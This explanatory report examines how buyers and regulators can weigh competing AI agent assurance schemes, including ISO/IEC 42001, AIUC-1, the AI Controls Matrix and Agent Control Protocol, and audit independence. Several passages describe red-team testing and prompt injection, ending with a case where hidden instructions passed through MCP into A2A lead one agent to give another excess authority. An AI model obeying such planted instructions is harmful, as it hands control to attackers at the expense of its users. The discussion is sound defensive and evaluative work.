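# How Regulators and Buyers Can Judge Competing Private AI Assurance Standards

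## What private AI assurance standards claim

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often without a person approving each step. It may search a mailbox, change a customer's record, write and run code, or send a payment. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) compares fifteen research papers with nine official standards and frameworks. According to the paper, agents differ from ordinary chatbots because their effects accumulate as they plan, call on outside services, keep a memory of earlier steps and act on the results. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but someone whose agent pays the wrong supplier has to get the money back. The paper also reports that a model's refusals in conversation do not reliably carry over to its use of tools, so a company cannot judge an agent by chatting with it.

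Assurance means gathering and reporting evidence that a system or an organisation meets stated requirements. The maker of an AI system, the company that uses it or an outside firm can do this, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The department counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which it valued at about £1.01 billion in 2024, though outside assurance firms made up a fairly small part of the market.

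Buyers, insurers and regulators rely on this evidence for different reasons. A bank buying a customer-service agent wants to know how it will behave in the bank's own systems, which the supplier has never seen. An insurer has to price the losses the agent might cause. A regulator has to decide whether following a given standard is enough to comply with the law. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) links demand for certificates to the lack of settled rules, noting that the EU has postponed some of its most demanding duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, while the US relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance.

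A standard is a document of requirements that someone can meet or fail to meet. A private standard comes from a company, a consortium or an individual rather than a government or a recognised standards body. A protocol is a technical specification for how pieces of software interact, and an agent governance protocol specifies how software should authorise, limit and record an agent's actions. The scope of a certificate or test is the exact set of systems, versions, sites, uses and dates it covers, and much of the trouble with assurance comes from readers who never check it.

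### Four kinds of offering

The offerings on the market in 2026 fall into four kinds, which differ in what they regulate and in who vouches for the result.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how its products behave. The standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly published it on 18 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). It is not strictly a private standard, because recognised bodies wrote it, but private firms sell the audits and certificates, and buyers weigh those certificates alongside certificates for private standards.

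The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), which is identical to the international edition, leaves many decisions to the organisation. The organisation first sets the boundaries of its AI management system. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI risks against them, and chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. It then compares those controls with a reference list in an annex. It may leave out listed controls if it justifies the omission in writing, and its own management approves the remaining risk. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate with different boundaries, controls and criteria for acceptable risk.

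AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. CEPA notes that the AWS, Google and Microsoft certificates cover parts of those companies' AI operations. A certificate gives customers evidence that an outside auditor has looked at how the company manages AI. CEPA cautions that it does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or make Claude impossible to misuse.

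AIUC-1 is a private certifiable standard that covers the AI agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, counts more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. A certified company undergoes quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and an annual review of its operational, legal and technical controls.

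Established bodies have begun to endorse AIUC-1. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit security organisation, opened its public registry of suppliers to an AIUC-1 mark. In October the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. These endorsements are evidence of market acceptance, but they do not resolve a problem Zeltser raises with the standard's text. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one, which one to put forward, and with which tools and data.

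The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes a control catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, which lists safeguards from which an organisation selects those that fit its role. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives in 18 domains, a questionnaire of 320 questions, and crosswalks, which are tables that match its clauses to those of other standards and laws, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and AIUC-1. A supplier can answer the questionnaire itself and file the answers in the Alliance's registry, or it can go further and pay for an outside audit. The same catalogue can therefore support either a self-declaration or a certification by an independent body.

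The crosswalk to AIUC-1 illustrates how partial any one of these documents is. Of the Matrix's 247 controls, 104 have no counterpart in AIUC-1. According to Bregkou, 97 of those concern matters such as physical security, staffing and business continuity, which AIUC deliberately leaves to older standards. That division is reasonable, but a buyer who asks only for AIUC-1 has no evidence on those matters.

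Self-published agent protocols are the newest of these standards and the least familiar to most buyers. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) specifies a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its action. Software at the checkpoint confirms the agent's identity, checks for a valid signed token that permits the action, and scores the risk, taking into account the agent's recent actions. It then admits, refuses or escalates the action. The software issues a single-use token for an admitted action and writes a signed entry in a log.

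The protocol keeps a history to catch sequences of requests that would each pass on their own. Fernandez ran 500 individually valid requests through a checker that used the same scoring without the history, and it approved all 500. The protocol let two go ahead autonomously, began to escalate after three actions and began to refuse after eleven. Fernandez supports the specification with reference software, 73 signed test vectors (set inputs with known correct outputs) and model checking, in which a computer searches the states of a mathematical model for any that break a stated rule. Fernandez alone wrote the requirements, the software and the tests, and labelled the document a "Draft Standard" on its title page.

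### How crowded the field is

Zenity's *Coalition Chaos* (2026) gives the most detailed count of related efforts. It covers 18 AI security initiatives, at least six of which launched between April and August 2026; others are years older. Seven of the 18 work on agent security. Six of these are Western industry or government efforts, including the Cloud Security Alliance and an agent standards initiative at NIST, the US standards agency, and the seventh is a Chinese state standards programme. Zenity found little visible coordination among them and warns that incompatible protocols may become entrenched before anyone reconciles them. Only two or three of the 18 work on certification and compliance.

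A few large companies take part in many of the initiatives. Google and Microsoft are each involved in ten and Anthropic in eight, and these companies also build many of the models that the initiatives are meant to secure. Zenity avoids drawing strong conclusions from this, because several of the newest initiatives have published no list of members and one alliance of more than 100 companies excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

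Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in portraying the field as disordered. It also chose what to count, and left out at least one well-backed project because its aim was not security. The 18 entries include coalitions that scan software for flaws or share intelligence about attacks, so the number is better evidence of how much activity there is than of how many standards a buyer must choose between. Even so, CX Today's *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense but Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers* raises the possibility of choice overload for companies that encounter several of these schemes at once.

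### From a published standard to a safe agent

A buyer who hears that a supplier meets a standard would like to conclude that the agent on offer is acceptably safe. Five separate claims lie between the existence of the standard and that conclusion:

1. The requirements are the right ones for the intended use.
2. The requirements cover the laws that the publisher names.
3. The system meets the requirements.
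4. The assessor was able to find faults and willing to report them.
5. The version that the assessor examined is the version in use.

The certificate supports the conclusion only if all five claims hold. Suppose a buyer is 90% confident of each claim, taking the earlier ones as given. The buyer's confidence in all five together is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This is the chance that the argument from certificate to safety is sound. The chance that the agent is safe may be higher, because a well-built agent can be safe even if its auditor was careless.

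Conforming to ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that its requirements are the right ones, because the standard defines conformity simply as "fulfilment of a requirement". A note under its definition of a control adds that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". For agents, Koch and Wellbrock observe that the ISO and NIST documents set out what an organisation should govern and monitor, but not where in the software a dangerous action should be blocked or what record should be kept in case the action is later disputed. A company could therefore satisfy every clause without having anything that stops an agent from making a bad payment.

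Some requirements will never become software checks. Koch and Wellbrock propose that a rule can be enforced while the agent runs only if the system can observe the event in time, the rule is clear enough to automate, and an intervention can still reduce the harm. A limit on payments made without approval would meet these conditions. A duty to treat customers fairly would usually be too unclear to automate, so someone has to judge it case by case. A standard that contains both kinds of requirement therefore gives two very different kinds of assurance.

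Readers can easily overestimate a standard's legal coverage. In the Matrix's crosswalk to the EU AI Act, 50 of the 247 controls have a full match in the Act, 112 have a partial match and 85 have none. These figures count the Alliance's own controls, so they don't show what share of the Act's duties the Matrix covers. CEPA also warns that ISO/IEC 42001 is not interchangeable with the separate European standard on quality management under the Act.

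Audits, tests and proofs mostly provide evidence about whether the system meets the requirements, and the value of that evidence depends on who examined the system and what they examined. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page from the British certifier, presents AIUC-1 as a way to show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in business. BSI itself audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Even a thorough auditor with that brief may never see what the agent does when an attacker hides instructions in an email. Incentives may also affect how willing auditors are to find problems, since Zeltser points out that the supplier picks the auditor and that audit firms compete for repeat business.

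The claim that the version in use matches the certified one is the most likely to become false without anyone noticing. A supplier can swap the underlying model or connect a new tool in an afternoon. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

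Each of the four offerings supplies evidence for a different stretch of this chain.

| Offering | What its evidence can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation manages AI as the standard requires, within boundaries it drew itself | How any particular agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent went through adversarial tests, and an auditor reviewed the controls around it | Other agents, later versions and untested uses |
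| AI Controls Matrix | A supplier, or an outside auditor, checked a list of safeguards | Whether those safeguards discharge a legal duty |
| Agent Control Protocol | The author's model obeys its stated rules, and the reference software can be run against published tests | Whether a company's own installation does the same |

A claim about one link is easily extended to the rest, as an announcement from August 2026 shows. KPMG (2026) reported that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to achieve AIUC-1 certification, and said that this reinforced its "leadership in trusted and governed AI". The certificate is for a single product, an agentic platform called aIQ Capture. It went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented answers and for prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads.

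Even if all of that is true, it establishes only that one system met one set of requirements. KPMG did not give pass rates, a version number or a list of the tools connected to the platform during the tests. The certified firm is KPMG LLP, the US member of a network of legally separate firms that operates in 138 countries. A reader who concludes that KPMG's AI is safe is assuming the other links. A client whose data will go through a different KPMG agent learns nothing about that agent from the 900 tests.

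## How a certificate is produced

Conformity assessment shows whether something meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for the field, divides it into selection, determination, review, attestation and surveillance. The same steps apply to a toaster and an AI agent. A certificate such as KPMG's is issued only near the end, and its value depends on who carried out the earlier steps and what they examined.

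### From selection to surveillance

Suppose a supplier sells an agent that issues refunds to a shop's customers, and a standard requires a person to approve every refund above $500.

During selection, the assessor decides what to examine: which version of the agent, which of its tools, and which records and how many. Careful work later can't make up for a bad choice here. For example, if the supplier puts forward only its English-language agent, the assessor won't find faults in the Spanish one.

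During determination, the assessor gathers facts. The assessor might read the approval policy, interview the staff who approve refunds, pull past refunds from the log, or try to talk the agent into paying $600 without approval. The policy shows only what the supplier intends. The log is better evidence, but it covers ordinary customers, few of whom were trying to cheat the agent. Only the attempted $600 refund shows how the agent behaves when someone tries to cheat it.

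In the review, someone checks whether the evidence is enough to support a conclusion. The ISO/IEC rules for certifiers bar the people who carried out an audit from deciding on the certificate, since an auditor who has spent two weeks with a client may find it awkward to fail them. The certifier then issues an attestation, such as a certificate, which is a formal statement that the supplier has shown it meets the requirements.

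Surveillance repeats some of these steps while the certificate is in force. It matters much more for the refund agent than for a toaster factory, because the factory builds to the same design for years, while the agent may run on a new model next month.

### What a sample can miss

Auditors rarely look at every record. Say the log holds 1,000 refunds above $500, and 50 of them, or 5%, went out without approval. An auditor picks 25 at random. Each has a 95% chance of being in order, so the chance that the auditor finds nothing wrong is roughly 0.95²⁵, or 28%. The auditor would need to check 59 records to bring that chance down to about 5%.

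A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 11% of the refunds lacked approval, an auditor who checked 25 would still find none of them about one time in twenty.

Real audits can do worse than this, because the calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty record and that the sample is random. An auditor who spots only four in five faulty records will report a clean sample about 36% of the time, and the formula no longer applies if the supplier picks the records. But auditors can do better than a random sample, for example by looking at the weeks just after a software update. For a check this simple, a computer could go through all 1,000 records, and a buyer might reasonably ask why the auditor took a sample.

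### Who assesses, and who checks the assessors

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessments by the assessor's interest in the result. In a first-party assessment, the supplier assesses its own product. A second-party assessment comes from a buyer or someone else with an interest in using the product, such as a bank that tests an agent before signing a contract. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both, and only this kind can lead to certification. However, the bank's results may be a better guide to its own risk than any certificate, because it tests the agent in its own systems and will lose money if the agent fails. Other buyers rarely see those results.

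Accreditation exists because an independent certifier may still be incompetent. An accreditation body examines a certifier's or laboratory's procedures, watches its staff at work, and can suspend its accreditation. Accreditation bodies, certifiers, and laboratories each work under a different standard.

| Standard | Who follows it | What they assess |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | How an organisation runs its processes |
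| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Whether a product meets its requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The particular items they test or calibrate |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Certifiers and laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system |

ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of these written for AI. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements on auditors' competence, impartiality and audit length, according to AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*. When BSI (2025) published the British edition that July, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and noted that AI developers provided many of the assurance services on offer in Britain.

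The new standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers only audits against ISO/IEC 42001. In ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), Esther Mallowah warns that people sometimes think it covers all AI audits. Mallowah is head of tech policy at ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, and also sits on BSI's AI committee. A firm's accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is not evidence that the firm can test an agent.

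A buyer looking at an older certificate can ask whether the certifier was accredited when it issued it, and under which rules. The US accreditation body, ANAB, granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. That was ten months before BSI published ISO/IEC 42006. The British accreditation body, UKAS, did not accredit its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, BSI, until January 2026, according to CEPA.

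### Why agents fit these tracks badly

This division of labour works best when an organisation, its product and a test item are easy to tell apart, which they are not with an agent. The refund agent's conduct depends on a model that one company trained, software that another wrote, and the permissions and refund policy that the shop chose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model creates two objects of regulation, the model and the agent, and that different companies may be answerable for them.

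An agent can also change without a new release, as it builds up memory and adjusts to feedback. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the EU AI Act's essential requirements.

A management-system certifier could examine how the refund agent's supplier assigns responsibility and manages risk without testing the agent. A product certifier would assess the agent itself, but the product must stay unchanged long enough for the certificate to be meaningful. A laboratory could attempt the $600 refund, but its report under ISO/IEC 17025 applies only to the item it tested, here one model with one set of tools. The buyer must combine these findings if no certification scheme does.

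### Four routes compared

A supplier can offer a buyer an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report, an AIUC-1 certificate or its own declaration. These differ mostly in who does which job.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate | Self-declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | ISO and IEC | The AICPA | AIUC, with outside contributors | Anyone, including the supplier |
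| Who examines | The certifier's auditors | An accounting firm | AIUC tests the agent; an audit firm examines the controls | The supplier |
| Who decides | The certifier | The accounting firm | The audit firm reports; AIUC issues the certificate | The supplier |
| Who checks the assessor | An accreditation body | State licensing boards and peer reviewers | AIUC | Nobody, unless a buyer or regulator asks for the evidence |
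| Who pays | The organisation | The organisation | The developer of the agent | The supplier |
| What period it covers | Three years, with annual surveillance | A date or period already past | Twelve months, with quarterly tests | Whatever the supplier states |

The ISO/IEC 42001 route separates the jobs most fully. ISO and IEC write the requirements but, as CEPA notes, ISO neither inspects companies nor awards certificates. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an outside certifier audits the organisation in two stages, first reviewing the documents and the design of the management system, then examining how well the system works in practice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from selling management-system consultancy, so a certifier cannot design a client's system and then certify it. The organisation still chooses and pays its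 certifier, which gives the certifier a commercial reason to be accommodating.

SOC 2 comes from accountancy and produces a report, whereas the ISO route produces a certificate. The AICPA writes criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The company describes its system, designs controls to meet the criteria, and signs an assertion about them. An independent accounting firm then examines the controls and gives its opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers the firm's tests of whether the controls worked over a stated period, often three to twelve months.

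A Type 2 report has a practical advantage over a certificate because it lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. A buyer can learn, for instance, that the supplier was slow to remove access for two of the 25 former employees in a sample. But the buyer has to read the report, because a supplier can truthfully say that it has a SOC 2 report even if the auditor gave a qualified opinion, meaning that something material was wrong.

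US states license the accountants, and other accountants periodically review each firm's work. The Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, calls the licensing regime rigorous. It also reported that the AICPA's Peer Review Board gave reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work, which suggests the profession sees a problem there. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC's credibility. SOC 2 also leaves out risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, so even an excellent report would not show whether the refund agent will pay a persuasive customer $600.

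A self-declaration is the cheapest route and has no outside check, but it can still be useful if it is precise. ISO/IEC 17050 sets out what a declaration should contain, including who is making it, the exact product and the requirements, and calls for the supplier to keep supporting documents. A supplier that signs such a declaration for a named version gives the buyer something specific to enforce. EU product law relies on such declarations for many goods and requires outside assessors, known as notified bodies, only in certain cases.

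### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is an attempt to join an audit of the organisation to tests of the agent. The process begins with scoping, when the supplier settles which agent to put forward. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the audit firm that was first to offer AIUC-1 audits, describes four further steps, which usually take four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC's team compares the supplier's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
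2. AIUC's team works with the supplier to close the gaps, which can include rewriting policies and technical work.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with scenarios drawn from real incidents, looking for invented answers, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and similar failures.
4. An audit firm evaluates the evidence and determines whether the supplier conforms.

AIUC then issues the certificate. In *AIUC-1 Explained*, Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says the auditor does the adversarial testing. But in its announcement of the partnership, Schellman (2026) says that AIUC performs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman handles evidence collection and reporting. Schellman is the better source because it is a party to the arrangement.

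The standard requires both safeguards and testing. Some requirements call for documents, such as a plan for AI failures, while others call for outside testing at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists quarterly third-party evaluations for high-risk advice, bias, deception and other harmful outputs among the safety requirements. But Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy the safety and society controls. These accounts are hard to reconcile on safety, though they may describe different editions because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. A buyer can find out whether a given certificate involved safety testing by asking for the test results.

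The number of tests varies widely between certificates. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories, more than six times the roughly 900 behind KPMG's certificate. Mindgard explains that the scenarios include many variants of the same attack, so a large total may reflect repetition more than breadth.

The testing also has no fixed end point. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* that AIUC runs a few rounds at each audit and that stopping is "a judgment call". He said this call is guided by how much assurance people in the market want and what they will pay for. Security testing generally works this way, but it means that how hard AIUC looks depends partly on the supplier's budget.

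AIUC-1 requires quarterly tests, while ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance is annual. The quarterly schedule suits a product that changes quickly, but Mindgard found no published procedure for a failed test and no stated grace period. So a buyer cannot tell whether a supplier that fails in March loses its certificate that month, has until June to fix the fault, or keeps the certificate for the rest of the year.

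Kvist described an experiment that some suppliers want, in which AIUC would certify an agent as a particular customer has installed it, for example a bank's support agent with that bank's own policies. This would make the certificate more useful to buyers because the agent AIUC tested would be much closer to the one they rely on.

### The dispute over AIUC's roles

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser calls this incentive chain the most consequential question about AIUC-1. Zeltser also reports security researcher Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step.

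AIUC earns more when more suppliers pass, and it controls both the requirements and the tests. Its staff help suppliers close gaps and then test the result, so a poor score may reflect badly on AIUC's own advice. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder, said in the same interview that the company's smallest client, with two or three employees, needed hands-on help to put the required security measures in place and fix the problems the tests had found.

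The ISO/IEC rules separate these jobs. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier may not act as a consultant to the clients whose products it certifies, and under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation body may not do the work it accredits others to do. Neither rule binds AIUC, because it runs the scheme on its own authority. A company can behave well without being bound, but a buyer then has only the company's word for it.

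The auditors provide a partial check. Sensiba says that they review production code, configuration and logs, and it names five other firms in the scheme, including BDO and Grant Thornton. AIUC's accreditation of Sensiba is provisional until Sensiba completes a witness audit, in which an assessor observes it at work. Schellman says that it acts only as an independent assessor, with no conflicts of interest. Even if every auditor is equally independent, that independence covers only the auditor's own part of the work. An auditor that concluded AIUC's tests were too easy would have to tell AIUC, which accredits it.

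The October 2026 offering with the AICPA may strengthen that part of the scheme. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the two existing products. Licensing boards that AIUC does not control supervise the accountants responsible for the SOC 2 half, but combining the products does not by itself extend outside supervision to the AIUC-1 tests.

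A reasonable argument for keeping the jobs together is that a company that sees test results, incidents and insurance claims can learn which requirements prevent losses and revise the standard within months. The founders cite the fire insurers of eighteenth-century Philadelphia, who wrote building rules and inspected houses because they paid when houses burned. They also cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, which insurers funded when household electricity began to cause fires.

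Those precedents fit AIUC less well than they appear to. In both, the people who set the rules either paid for fire losses themselves or were funded by those who did. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC started with $15 million from a round led by the technology investor Nat Friedman. AIUC's backers are venture investors, who do best if the company grows fast.

### How much of the risk AIUC keeps

Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The founders answer that AIUC, unlike the agencies, suffers too if the agents it certifies cause losses, so it has a reason to keep the standard strict. Kvist says insurance gives the company "skin in the game".

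How much AIUC stands to lose from claims depends on its contract with insurers. In the interview, whose host had invested in AIUC, Dattani said the company would become a managing general agent. Such a firm designs policies and assesses risks for insurers, who put up the capital and pay the claims. AIUC's pay would depend on the insurers' underwriting profit, which is roughly premiums minus claims and expenses, so it would receive little or nothing after large losses. Dattani said AIUC preferred this to putting up its own capital.

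Losses on certified agents would therefore reduce AIUC's income, while the insurers would pay the claims. Neither founder gave a percentage, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that policies on certified agents bring in $1 million in premiums, that there are no expenses, and that AIUC receives a quarter of any underwriting profit and nothing else. If claims are $300,000, the profit is $700,000, of which AIUC receives $175,000 and the insurers keep $525,000. If claims are $3 million, AIUC receives nothing and the insurers lose $2 million. AIUC absorbs $175,000 of the $2.7 million increase in claims, or about 6%.

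This arrangement gives AIUC an incentive to prevent ordinary losses. While the insurers are in profit, every extra dollar of claims costs AIUC 25 cents. Once claims pass $1 million, its pay is zero, so a further $10 million of claims would cost it nothing more under the contract. The incentive is therefore weakest for rare disasters, and a few thousand tests are also least likely to reveal the risk of those.

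The example favors AIUC by leaving out its other income. Mindgard says that AIUC also keeps a commission on the premiums it writes, plus any profit-related commission. AIUC charges for certification too, and Kvist broadly accepted a price range of five to six figures. Ten clients paying $100,000 each would bring in $1 million a year, regardless of how the insurance performed.

Insurance also gives AIUC a financial reason to be strict only about the agents and harms it covers. Suppliers can buy a certificate without a policy, and a failure by an uninsured agent produces no claim. ElevenLabs was the first company to insure its agents on the basis of an AIUC-1 certificate, and TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes cover for data leaks and for financial losses from invented answers. AIUC-1 also has controls against harm to society,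 such as the use of an agent in cyberattacks. If a policy excludes such harm, it gives AIUC no financial reason to enforce those controls strictly.

Kvist also argued that, regardless of commission, the insurers would refuse to work with AIUC after large losses, putting it out of business. That is a serious threat to a company with one line of work, and it partly distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, which survived 2008. But the insurers would act only after the losses had happened, and a young company may collect several years of fees before enough claims arrive to reveal a lax standard.

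The insurers have money at stake and the strongest reason to find out whether the tests are any good, but they have stayed largely out of public view. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* repeats the company's phrase "leading insurers" without naming one, and Mindgard reports only that Beazley, a specialist insurer, "has been named" as a partner. If a named insurer had checked AIUC's test results itself before taking on the risk, that would be better evidence for the certificate than the founders' share of the profits.

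## What a standards body's procedure adds

AIUC decides what AIUC-1 requires, and Fernandez alone decided what Agent Control Protocol requires, but ISO/IEC 42001 went through committees and national votes. Even a perfect audit can't make up for a bad requirement, so a buyer needs some reason to think whoever wrote a standard heard from people who could see its weaknesses.

An engineer could write the refund agent's $500 approval rule in a minute and never notice that a customer can get around it by asking for two refunds of $300. Someone who has run a returns desk would probably spot this at once. Much of a standards body's procedure exists to bring objections like this to the people drafting the standard and make them awkward to ignore.

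### The parts of a recognised procedure

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a practical reason to define good procedure. Its rules push governments to base technical regulations on international standards, and governments disagreed about which documents deserved that name. In 2000 a WTO committee adopted six principles:

- **Transparency:** the body publishes its plans and drafts early enough for outsiders to comment.
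- **Openness:** interested parties from every WTO member can take part.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the procedure favours no supplier or country.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** the standard meets a real need in markets or regulation.
- **Coherence:** the body avoids duplicating or contradicting other bodies' work.
- **Development dimension:** developing countries get help to take part.

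The committee named no approved bodies, so a private scheme could in principle qualify.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the American organisations that write standards, turns similar ideas into rules that an outsider can check. Under its Essential Requirements, a standards developer must announce each project and open the draft to public comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. No single interest, such as manufacturers, should normally hold a majority of the committee, or more than a third of it for a safety standard. The committee must consider each objection and explain its decision in writing to the objector, who can then appeal. The developer must revise, reaffirm or withdraw the standard at least every five years.

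ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, which vote on each document. They define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest, so a single objector can't block a standard.

| ISO/IEC stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member proposes a new standard | Two-thirds of the committee members who vote agree, and several promise experts |
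| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | The experts consider the draft ready |
| Committee | National bodies on the committee comment | The committee reaches consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the committee members who vote are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text over eight weeks | The same thresholds |
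| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | A review follows within five years |

This procedure leaves a record of who took part, what they objected to and how the committee answered. A private publisher could keep the same record and show it to buyers. AIUC, one such publisher, has outside contributors, but it can disregard their comments unless they have votes or a right of appeal.

### Why the IETF asks for running code

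The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols. Anyone can join its discussions. Participants speak for themselves, and a chair judges, without a formal vote, whether the group has reached "rough consensus". A new protocol normally becomes a Proposed Standard first. To reach the top grade, Internet Standard, it needs wide use and at least two independent implementations that work together. ISO's stages don't require this kind of evidence.

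Suppose an agent protocol gives each permission token a lifetime of 300 seconds. One team starts counting when the checkpoint issues the token, and another starts when the agent first presents it. Each team's software passes its own tests, but when the teams connect their software, one side accepts tokens that the other treats as expired. The protocol's author is unlikely to find this fault alone, because he or she already knows when the 300 seconds should start.

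The test suits agent protocols because they exist to connect software from different companies. A shop's agent might have to satisfy a payment company's checkpoint and write to a third company's log. Fernandez's 73 test vectors would help a second team, but until someone builds the protocol from the text alone, the vectors mainly show that Fernandez's own software works as intended. A management-system standard has no equivalent test because one company's risk process never has to exchange messages with another's.

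Two working implementations show that the text is clear, but not that it is safe, because both teams can build the same security hole from the same sentence. The IETF also rarely awards its top grade. It published TLS 1.3, which encrypts a great deal of web traffic, at a lower grade, Proposed Standard, so a buyer shouldn't hold a missing top grade against a protocol.

### What a label or number shows

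Self-published protocols often carry identifiers that look like signs of approval. An arXiv number shows that someone posted a paper on a public server on a certain date. arXiv moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but they do not referee it. Zenodo, a repository run by CERN, issues a DOI (a permanent identifier) for almost anything a user uploads. Refereed journal articles also have DOIs, so readers can easily mistake a Zenodo DOI for a sign of peer review. Authors choose their own version numbers, so version 3.0 may have had no more outside readers than version 1.0.

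These identifiers are still useful because they fix the exact text, so a buyer and an auditor can be sure they are reading the same document. They also show who published an idea first.

"Draft standard" needs more care because it once had a precise meaning. Until 2011 it was an IETF grade that a protocol could earn only with two independent, interoperating implementations. Fernandez uses the term on a title page, where it carries no such requirement. A supplier may also truthfully say that it has submitted a protocol to the IETF when it has only posted an Internet-Draft, which anyone can do and which expires after six months.

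### Testing protocols clause by clause

A carefully worded specification lets outsiders check whether anyone follows it. Internet protocol specifications use MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for strong advice and MAY for an option, so a reader can pull out each clause and test it. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied this method to five agent protocols. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to pass tasks to each other.

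Zheng and Zhang collected each protocol's documents and extracted every clause that affected behaviour or safety, noting its strength and source. For MCP, they found 37 clauses in eight documents. They then used model checking to look for sequences of events that would violate any of 11 security principles, and converted those sequences into tests for real software.

The search found 33 violations. The clearest one involves MCP, whose specification says that servers "MUST sanitize tool outputs", meaning they must clean the text a tool returns before an agent reads it. Without that cleaning, the agent is more exposed to prompt injection. Zheng and Zhang report that the official software kit doesn't clean the text. The kit's maintainers could reply that the duty falls on whoever builds a server with it. Even so, a buyer who hears that a product "uses MCP" can't assume that anything cleans the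 text.

Most of the other violations are probably less serious than the word "violation" suggests, because Zheng and Zhang wrote the 11 principles themselves and a protocol can violate one by never mentioning its subject. Only two of the nine examples they classify break a MUST. They were right to separate these cases, because a supplier that breaks its own rule has a different problem from one whose rules say too little.

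Zheng and Zhang also modelled what happens when protocols work together, and 20 of the 21 safety properties they checked failed. In one case, hidden instructions arrive through an MCP tool, cross a bridge into A2A and lead one agent to give another more authority than it should have. They say these failures can't be detected by studying each protocol alone. A committee that reviews one protocol at a time would therefore miss them, even if its membership were balanced.

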